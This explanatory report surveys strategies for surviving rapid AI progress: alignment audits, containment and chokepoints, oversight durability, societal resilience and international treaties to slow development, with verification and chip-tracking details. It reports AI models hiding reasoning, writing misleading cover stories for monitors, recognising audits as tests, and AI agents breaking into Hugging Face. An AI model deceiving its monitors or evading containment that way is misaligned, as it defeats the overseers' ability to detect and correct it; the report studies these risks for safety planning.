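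OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes pause training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy while it strengthened its controls. But a pause does not necessarily free resources for safety. When new security rules later restricted work on its Astra models, about 85% of the computing power freed in the workloads OpenAI analysed went to other models.

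OpenAI has detected misalignment mainly by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He does not believe any laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

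Google DeepMind's safety team used to focus on methods that might work for superintelligence and avoided working on the company's current products. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain that the team now works closely with the people who train Gemini, because near-future versions might drive AI research. The team also studies debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent cannot find the false step. The team has devised a form of debate in which the opponent instead estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The dishonest debater then has to say which estimate is wrong, and its own confusing argument makes that hard.

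Anthropic expects to consistently run systematic alignment audits by the time AI can fully automate research. But in October 2026 it retired the alignment goal in its public safety roadmap while it considered which goals would be most effective. The roadmap still has dated targets for security, safeguards and policy, but the only alignment commitment with a time limit is to publish updates to the principles Anthropic trains its models on.

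Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models with human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Patel (2026) summarizes him in *Paul Christiano* as giving no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the explosion.

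### How good the checks have to be

Someone who expects most powerful AI systems to be misaligned can still support this strategy if people can recognise the exceptions. Suppose that a company keeps training new models until one passes its audits, that each attempt is independent, and that aligned models always pass. If a is the chance that an attempt produces an aligned model, and m is the chance that a misaligned one slips through, then

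P(misaligned | passes) = (1 − a)m / [(1 − a)m + a]

| Share of attempts that are aligned | Risk if the audits miss 5% of misaligned models | Risk if they miss 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 83% | 9% |

With very good audits, a company could do fairly well even if nine in ten attempts produced a misaligned model. If 99 in 100 did, it would need about 90 attempts to get a model that passed the audits, and an explosion would leave almost no time for that many. The strategy can work despite a high probability of misalignment as long as aligned systems are not extremely rare, the audits miss very few misaligned ones, and there is time for repeated attempts.

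If six audits each missed 30% of misaligned models and failed independently, together they would miss about 0.07%. But if 5% of misaligned models could recognise all six as tests and behave well in each, the audits would miss at least that 5%. A company therefore gains more from adding a different kind of audit than from improving one that has the same weakness as the others.

Researchers can measure some of this before they have to rely on it. Anthropic proposes that one team build misaligned models designed to get past every audit, to see whether any succeed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar contest in which an AI hides errors in a body of research and AI-assisted reviewers try to find them. If the reviewers do well, that is only modest evidence of safety, because a real misaligned system might behave in ways nobody thought to imitate.

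The strategy would fail if such tests showed that the checks get worse as AI systems become more capable, before those systems can solve the harder parts of alignment. Passing an audit would then be weaker evidence of alignment with each generation, and more automated research could not make up for it, because people would be less and less able to tell whether that research was sound. A company that discovered this would have to stop building more capable systems while it still could.

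## Containing powerful systems and making society resilient

People may fail to align powerful AI systems in time, or may be unable to tell whether they have succeeded. Containment and resilience are strategies for both cases. Containment limits what an AI system can reach or do, so that a system with bad goals would not cause a catastrophe. Resilience means preparing society to withstand and recover from the harm AI systems do.

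Banks already contain their staff by limiting what one person can do alone. A clerk who needs a second signature for large transfers cannot empty the accounts, even if the bank has completely misjudged her character.

### What to limit

A developer can limit an AI system's access, for example by running it on computers with no internet connection. The developer can also require approval for certain actions, such as spending money or changing a power station's settings, and limit what the system knows by leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data.

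Luuk argues that governments should concentrate on limits like these and worry less about how intelligent the systems are. He breaks down a system's ability to affect the world, which he calls competence, as

competence = IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning everything the system can do with its permissions, tools and physical access. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The first term covers plans that need original thought, and the second covers following known procedures. The third covers effects that need neither. Luuk's example is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm without understanding economics or public health.

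Because control appears in every term, the formula equals C × (1 + K + IK). Halving a system's control therefore halves its competence. Removing all of its intelligence reduces its competence by at most a third, from 3C to 2C if I and K both start at 1.

Luuk calls the formula an accounting device and did not derive it from data, so the exact proportions mean little. The formula also treats intelligence and control as separate, although a more intelligent system may be better at gaining control. Luuk replies that the speed at which it could gain control depends on how people have designed the things it might target. For example, if an action requires two people to turn physical keys, persuading one of them is not enough.

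He calls such safeguards chokepoints, and he added them to his simulation of agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. In a purely digital setting without chokepoints, an agent that deliberately chose the best hypothesis nine times in ten finished 8.6 times as fast as one that did so one time in ten. With chokepoints, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The advantage shrinks because a fixed delay lengthens a fast agent's work by a larger proportion. For example, if one agent needs 10 days for a project and another needs 86, adding 40 days of waiting to both gives 50 and 126 days, so the faster agent is only 2.5 times as fast.

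The chokepoints in the simulation delay the agents' requests but never block them. In reality, a delay protects people only if someone reviews the request in that time and can recognise whether it is dangerous.

A more basic objection is that every complex system contains some flaw that would let a superintelligence take control, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk grants that containment would then be futile and only alignment would be left. But he points out that the superintelligence would also need the access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on what people are protecting, so they can make some things much safer than others.

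Luuk argues against limiting a system's intelligence, whether takeoff is fast or slow. If it is fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence as quickly as it improves itself, so people have to contain it in advance. If it is slow enough for people to intervene, it is also slow enough for limits on control and knowledge to work. However, a government could also limit intelligence in advance by stopping companies from training more capable systems.

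Luuk objects to limiting intelligence because less intelligent systems are less useful and another developer would build a more intelligent one anyway. But contained systems are less useful too, and he acknowledges that commercial pressure will push companies to grant broad permissions and drop slow approvals. Either kind of limit would therefore have to apply to every leading developer. His argument is more convincing as a reason not to rely on limiting intelligence alone, since even a mediocre system can do great harm if people give it too much control.

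Automated AI research is hard to contain because a system that designs its own successor needs extensive knowledge of AI and access to code and chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to take place on isolated networks. Isolation would make it harder for a system to escape, but it would not stop a misaligned system from passing on its goals to the successor it builds, which the company might later release.

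### Why containment works best early

People overseeing AI systems weaker than themselves can understand most of what the systems propose and will probably notice mistakes in any attempt to get past the precautions. They lose both advantages with stronger systems. They can use other AI systems as overseers, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that current methods might not work for superhuman systems and that nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned.

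*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between the capability of AI systems and people's means of controlling them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the precautions may have been much stronger than necessary to begin with. The gap may also be dangerous already, even if it is not widening.

To illustrate how an explosion changes this, suppose capability and control are both measured in years of AI progress at the recent pace, where control means the most capable system the precautions can hold. Suppose also that the precautions can currently hold a system two years ahead of today's. If capability advances by one year per year and the precautions improve half as fast, containment lasts 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 years.

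If an explosion makes capability advance by ten years per year, containment lasts only 2 / (10 − 2) years, or three months, even if precautions improve four times as fast as before. For containment to last four years again, precautions would have to improve by 9.5 years per year, which is 19 times as fast as before, while capability advances only ten times as fast. So if precautions start out improving more slowly than capability, an explosion shortens the useful life of containment unless it speeds up precautions by a larger factor than it speeds up capability. Such a large speedup in precautions seems unlikely, because people learn which ones they need partly from failures, and each failure takes time to understand.

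### Reports from inside the companies

By late 2026, some of the people closest to the strongest AI systems thought containment was already failing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports the views of more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

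The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

The sources are anonymous and the article does not describe the tests, so outsiders cannot judge how good the precautions were or how close any model came to doing serious damage. But the account is consistent with the public record, which shows that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. It also suggests that containment can become difficult before AI outperforms people at everything, since the article says the internal models had not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. A system much better than its overseers at breaking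 into computers may be hard to contain even if it is worse than them at many other things.

Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep the models away from criminals, but they could still do AI research inside the company, which is where an explosion would probably begin, and outsiders couldn't use them to strengthen their own defences. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It had delayed the initial training of one recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Companies that take containment seriously may have to slow down whenever their precautions fall behind.

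### Whether oversight can last

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could oversee misaligned superintelligent systems forever. Their first reason is that every method of oversight depends on something fallible. A person who must approve an action may miss the danger, and a shutdown switch may not work. Over thousands of years, even small chances of failure add up, so oversight would have to be nearly perfect.

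AI could help people improve their precautions, perhaps faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety and capability would progress unevenly, so new abilities would still sometimes get ahead of the precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the precautions work perfectly in 99 years out of every 100 and the remaining year brings a 5% risk of destruction. Over 3,000 years there would be 30 dangerous years, and humanity would have only about a 21% chance of surviving them all. Over 30 years, however, the risk would be only about 1.5%. The argument is therefore much stronger against permanent oversight than against relying on oversight for a few decades.

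Even over thousands of years, the cumulative risk does not have to approach certainty. If the annual risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the total would never exceed about 18%. However, it is uncertain whether the annual risk would keep falling.

Cappelen and colleagues think that success would prevent this. If people had powerful systems that were perfectly safe, researchers would try to make them more powerful. Developers would also be tempted to give up a little control for a large gain in power. As evidence, they point out that many existing AI systems have almost no chance of doing serious harm, yet developers have not settled for them. Developers would face the same temptation with aligned systems, but those systems would not be working against their overseers in the meantime.

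### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning some models and restricting access to others would not be enough. In November 2026 they announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation that will study AI's effects and how institutions can adapt to them.

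Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of social change will depend more on how people and organisations change than on progress in AI. For example, AI may help scientists discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues see established institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform, and ask whether computer simulations could replace part of drug testing. In their view, AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove these obstacles and critics who focus on slowing down AI both pay too little attention to what happens after someone builds a capable system.

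Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan regular tests that could give early warning of recursive self-improvement. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

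Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable result, in which an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main event. AI's successes in mathematics do not settle the disagreement. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, but checking a proof is much easier than judging whether a research question is worth asking.

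Slow institutions are a weak safeguard mainly because they only slow down those who need their cooperation. A company has to wait for a regulator before selling a new drug, but a misaligned system can attack a hospital without permission, and the hospital may then need weeks of approvals to repair its computers. Slow institutions can therefore make AI's benefits arrive gradually without slowing its dangers. This supports the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want, but it is a reason not to expect institutional delays to keep people safe.

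Organisations may also adopt AI quickly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that its use lags decades behind innovation where safety matters. By December 2026, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) had found that AI was rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that operators were adopting it faster than they could guard against the risks.

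Dependence on AI also makes containment harder. A power company can switch off a misbehaving AI system only if it can still run the grid without it, for example by keeping manual controls and staff who know how to use them. Cappelen and colleagues add that the more deeply people build AI into their lives and economies, the harder it will be for them to resist developing it further.

### Defences that can and cannot move at AI speed

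AI can speed up some defences much more than others. Chan and colleagues expect that attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI in largely digital fields such as computer security. Defences against a biological virus are slower, because people have to make and deliver vaccines.

The invented figures below show the effect of AI that does its share of the work ten times as fast.

| | Work AI can speed up | Work AI cannot speed up | Total without AI | Total with AI |
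|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a software flaw | 28 days | 12 days | 40 days | about 15 days |
| Providing a vaccine | 30 days | 400 days | 430 days | 403 days |

The repair becomes much faster, but this may still not be enough. Suppose an attacker also used to need 40 days to find and exploit the flaw, and AI can speed up all of that work. The attacker now needs only four days, so a company that used to finish its repair just in time is exposed for about 11 days. Chan and colleagues note that human procedures could slow defenders even in computer security. In this example, the 12 days might be spent on meetings, tests and waiting for a convenient time to restart the machines.

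The company could keep up by letting AI install repairs without waiting for people. But that would let an AI system change the company's most important software, which containment is supposed to prevent. An operator that does not trust its defensive AI must accept some delay, so resilience at AI speed depends partly on alignment.

Vaccines have the opposite problem, because AI hardly shortens the total time they take. If AI progressed ten times faster than before, it would make about 11 years' worth of progress in those 403 days. People would therefore need most of their defences ready before they knew what the threat was. Better ventilation and stockpiles of masks, for example, give some protection against viruses nobody has seen before. Spare vaccine factories could shorten some of the work that AI cannot.

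Chan and colleagues recommend funding medical countermeasures and keeping emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including a loss of control. They warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. The money could make a large difference in a gradual takeoff, but in a fast one, most of what it buys would have to be in place beforehand.

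### Gradual and fast takeoffs

Containment and resilience both work well if takeoff is gradual. When containment fails, the system will often be too weak to do irreparable harm, and the developer can improve its precautions before building the next one. Society also has time to get vaccine factories and new regulations working before the threats change. People might then survive many alignment failures, as long as they learned from each one and could still switch systems off.

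In a fast takeoff, resilience depends mostly on what people prepared beforehand, plus any digital defences they are willing to hand over to AI. These measures could still prevent a disaster caused by criminals or by an earlier, weaker AI system. They offer much less protection against a misaligned superintelligence, which could look for a weakness nobody had prepared for.

Containment might last only a few months in a fast takeoff, but those months could be unusually valuable. If contained AI systems did alignment research ten times as fast as people, three months of their work would equal two and a half years of human research, provided people could check it. A company that spent those three months mainly on increasing capability would end up with a more dangerous system and weaker containment.

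Containment can give lasting protection against some dangers. A weapon that requires two people to turn physical keys is safer whether the threat comes from a misaligned AI, a criminal or a faulty computer, and the keys still work when a new model appears. Containment of superintelligent systems themselves is much less likely to last while developers keep making them more powerful. If developers stopped at a level that people could still contain, the precautions could keep improving while the systems stayed the same, and containment might last as long as everyone kept to the limit.

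## Slowing or halting AI development by agreement

Countries would have to act together to stop AI development at a level people can still contain, because a country that stops alone gains only a little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimates that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

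*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a lone leader that stops while a rival is six months behind. The rival needs 12 months to catch up. At first, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but it has less to copy as the gap closes, so its progress slows. These numbers are assumptions about a scenario, but even a year is a short delay, so serious proposals involve at least the United States and China.

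MIRI's treaty, published in November 2025, would halt AI advances beyond a set level. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, mainly proposes a slowdown that caps the pace of advances. It describes, year by year, how the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

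| | *AI 2040* | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on capability** | A ceiling that rises in steps, then stays near the level of top human experts from about 2035 to 2040 | No further advance towards superintelligence |
| **Training runs** | Allowed under the ceiling, in audited data centres | Banned above 10^24 operations, and subject to approval and monitoring above 10^22 |
| **AI research** | Companies publish it | States ban the dangerous part |
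| **Response to a breakdown** | Destroy the computing power built since the deal | Sanctions, then disruption of the offending project |
| **End** | About 2040, or later if alignment takes longer | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly after decades |

### What the limits cap

MIRI sets its thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat that training run but let people keep using the model. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training makes an AI system dangerous. They want to halt development before AI can automate AI research. AI already does a growing share of that research, so there may not be much time left.

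In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why halting AI development is much easier before a dangerous model exists than afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but not every office with eight. A government also couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, because even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

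*AI 2040* accepts this danger to get the models' help. Companies train increasingly capable systems, and both countries raise the ceiling on capability at the same time. In *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, guarded data centres contain the systems. Their connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the model does. Once the systems match top human experts, the ceiling stops rising while the systems work on alignment.

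This is the most important disagreement between the two proposals. *AI 2040* depends on containment holding while potentially misaligned expert-level systems do useful research. MIRI's treaty does not depend on this, but it loses the benefit of that research. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first such systems could solve alignment quickly and think building better ones would be too dangerous.

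### Who counts the chips

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and few factories make them. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and the two governments send auditors to the factories. Existing chips are harder to track, but most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would then move these chips to licensed sites that the other country may inspect.

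Under MIRI's treaty, police and intelligence agencies would also search for chips by studying electricity use, questioning whistleblowers and making surprise inspections. Owners could keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 would take about two weeks to reach the 10^22 threshold and about four years to reach 10^24.

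Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are being used for, preferably without learning company or military secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, including the properties of a training run and the amount of computing power used.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme, they would install simple devices built only for verification in each data centre. They would also build a data centre that both sides trust, where programs would check confidential records and report only whether the records comply with the rules. Both sides could read the programs' code beforehand to confirm that it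 would not pass on anything else, whereas a human inspector might remember secrets. An article in Lawfare describes a demonstration of this approach by the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

The devices that *AI 2040* requires would take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion. That is cheap compared with the data centres, and time is the more serious problem. A government that ordered the devices only after an intelligence explosion began might not receive them until it was over. If the devices were not ready, or a rival did not trust them, a government could still switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they had no power, but it would lose the chips' benefits.

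### Why a limit on compute wears out

Limiting the number of operations used in training is less useful if companies can build much better AI with the same number. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of the operations used had usually been too high. A cap of 10^26 would therefore have allowed Anthropic to train most of that year's models.

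A lower cap would stop more training runs at first, but algorithmic progress would make it less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10^24 operations to train when the treaty comes into force, an equally capable model would take about 3.7 × 10^22 three years later at the slowest of these rates. The 16 exempt chips could then train it in under eight weeks instead of four years. At the fastest rate, they could train it in under a month only one year after the treaty comes into force. Such a training run would still be illegal without approval, but inspectors might never learn of it.

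Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Governments could lower the thresholds each time this happened, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers.

A cap on compute slows algorithmic progress somewhat. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Researchers who could not do large runs might never discover how good it was. But some methods work well at small scale too, so a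 long agreement must also limit either the research or the models that result from it.

### How inspectors would monitor research

MIRI's treaty would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, such as work on training one large model across many small clusters. It would allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking that countries comply with such a ban, and some have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and the country's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also interview researchers, use AI to screen companies' code, and look for models that have improved without explanation.

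Early research leaves few traces, however. Scher cites a finding that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations in two leading open models. He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Researchers often also need larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

The researchers may be easier to monitor than their computers. Probably at most tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and a government that recruited many of the best for a secret project would have trouble hiding it. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law. If progress fell in proportion, a threshold that would otherwise need tightening after one year might last at least ten. This advantage could disappear once AI systems do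 the research, because anyone with suitable chips can copy them.

*AI 2040* takes almost the opposite approach, in which companies publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques but keep customers' conversations private. The essay *total research transparency would be nice* suggests that people could then learn which practices are dangerous and stop them. Companies would also have less reason to race for discoveries, because they could not keep them secret.

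But anyone running a secret project could read the same publications. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage from the scenario in which researchers come close to a method that lets AI learn on the job from little data. Companies and non-profits all over the world quickly notice the breakthrough, which would be "a huge gift" to covert projects. The scenario's remedy, a public debate about what to do, seems weak because nobody can withdraw an idea that everyone has read. Openness makes more sense for a ten-year agreement, in which faster safety research may be worth the risk, than for one that has to last thirty years.

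### Measuring the models themselves

An agreement could also limit AI systems by their measured ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's figures for one such measure and proposed that all developers use it. A language model learns to predict text before it learns to follow instructions. This measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of one half. Better models have lower losses, whether the improvement comes from chips, algorithms or data, so a company could not get round a limit on loss just by finding a better algorithm.

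*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main part of OpenAI's proposal, under which developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test is between about 0.70 and 0.68.

An agreement to slow or halt AI development would have to come soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Reducing the loss from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

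Davidmanheim objects that the figures are not comparable between companies, because Anthropic splits text into more fragments. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 120 fragments and the other into 160, their average losses per fragment are 1.00 and 0.75. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would easily fix this, but the developers would have to keep that text out of their training data.

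A more serious weakness is that loss doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after this stage of training. A company could therefore improve its models a great deal without changing their loss. Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but he thinks loss has drawbacks that a complete system would need to make up for. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures.

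An agreement could also measure the pace of progress directly. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of capability improvement from before AI contributed much, provided that AI research by AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company had already met it. This measure comes closest to detecting an intelligence explosion itself, but it gives a warning only after the acceleration has begun. An agreement would probably need to combine it with loss, tests of finished models and a count of chips.

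### What one government can require

The companies hold most of the necessary data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

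Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider making companies report the most important figures, including the share of research that AI does, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and how the company divides its spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Companies would also report how they decide to use new systems internally, how they oversee them, and what goes wrong. Independent evaluators could test each system before the company uses it for research, or work inside the company as bank supervisors do in banks. Anthropic already publishes some of these figures. It announced plans in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

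With this information, a government could limit how quickly capabilities may increase, or require better monitoring before a company expands its automated research. It could also arrange in advance for data centre operators to pause particular research workloads, so that they could stop an experiment without switching off a hospital's AI system running in the same building. Kokotajlo suggests a simpler rule that reserves 80% of a company's compute for customers and leaves 20% for research and development.

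Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing every company except its favourite. Limits in one country might also increase global risk if a rival country keeps racing. In Gan's model, a ceiling on monthly risk makes the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when AI is very capable and the rival can catch up.

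Kokotajlo still thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. But the danger remains in Gan's model, which already assumes that dependence. Reporting requirements and preparations for a pause pose much less of this danger than limiting the pace of development, because they do not slow the leader down.

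### What happens to a cheat, and how the limits end

Under MIRI's treaty, members would respond to a serious violation with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to disrupt the project. *AI 2040* proposes making cheating less rewarding by letting the United States and China each destroy the computing power the other has built since the agreement. Each could control switches that disable the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or attacking its rival's territory.

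The two proposals end very differently. In *AI 2040*, people give the expert-level systems the final say over dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, once they are very confident that the systems are aligned. Elected politicians and other leaders still make ordinary policy. In the story, superintelligence follows in 2040, but the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan.

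Scher and colleagues would lift the limits only after alignment researchers had built up years of success and agreed on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the more powerful systems. They accept that this could take decades. If a secret project seemed close to success before then, leaders might have to either leave it alone or abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

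*Introducing Plan A* says an agreement is unlikely to last that long. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the limits expired in 2026. As a hypothetical example, an agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The risk of collapse is a good reason to use the time well, but it does not show that ten years would be enough. If alignment takes thirty years, ending the limits early would also be a failure, because AI development would resume before alignment was solved.

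### Overhang

If an agreement collapses, countries could resume the race with far more chips than they had when they stopped. Kokotajlo expects they might have 10 or 100 times as many. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. The resulting explosion could be much faster than the one the agreement prevented. The extra chips might even make an explosion possible where none was before, if a shortage of chips for experiments had been holding AI research back.

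The growing stock of chips also weakens the agreement while still in force. Gan models two countries that have both paused. At first, the weaker one would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. After 24 months of growth in compute, it would need only 5.7 months. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating requires more monitoring, and below about 6.9 months the burden of monitoring exceeds the countries' gains from cooperating.

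| Assumption in Gan's model | How long cooperation remains worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

The pause in *AI 2040* has to last about 60 months. Its policy of letting other companies and countries catch up makes the pause harder to sustain, because evenly matched rivals have less time to respond. In Gan's model, a rival that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Gan chose the values that each country places on winning and on safety, so month 18.9 is not a reliable date to plan around. But any pause that lets chips accumulate faces the same problem.

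*AI 2040* proposes destroying the new chips, which would largely solve the problem. But this method would have to work when the two governments had just stopped trusting each other, and it would not destroy the algorithms discovered in the meantime. Scher and colleagues considered a stronger remedy, dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of present AI.

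A failed slowdown is not necessarily worse than none, because safety research also accumulates during it. In Gan's calibration, each year of this research cuts the risk at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. After two years, the renewed race would have to be about eight times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. That figure rests on a generous assumption about how much safety research achieves. If researchers learned nothing useful, overhang would make a failed slowdown worse than none.

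Overhang therefore means that a government should require better odds of success before it tries. In the earlier example, a failed attempt subtracted 0.10 from the chance of survival in a fast takeoff, so an attempt needed about a 17% chance of success to be worth making. If a collapse subtracted 0.20 instead, the attempt would need about a 29% chance.

### Secret projects

If a country had ten million AI chips, the 1.5% that inspectors might miss would amount to 150,000, which is more than a frontier training run requires. The AI Futures Project nevertheless estimates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

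That estimate depends on how much AI research needs compute. Suppose that a country using all its chips would reach superintelligence in one year. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need about eight years. If it rises only with the fourth root, the project would need about three. These estimates leave out the country's published research, which would help the project, and the difficulty the project would have buying new chips. Uncertainty about whether compute holds back AI research therefore affects how long a pause can safely last, as well as whether an explosion happens at all.

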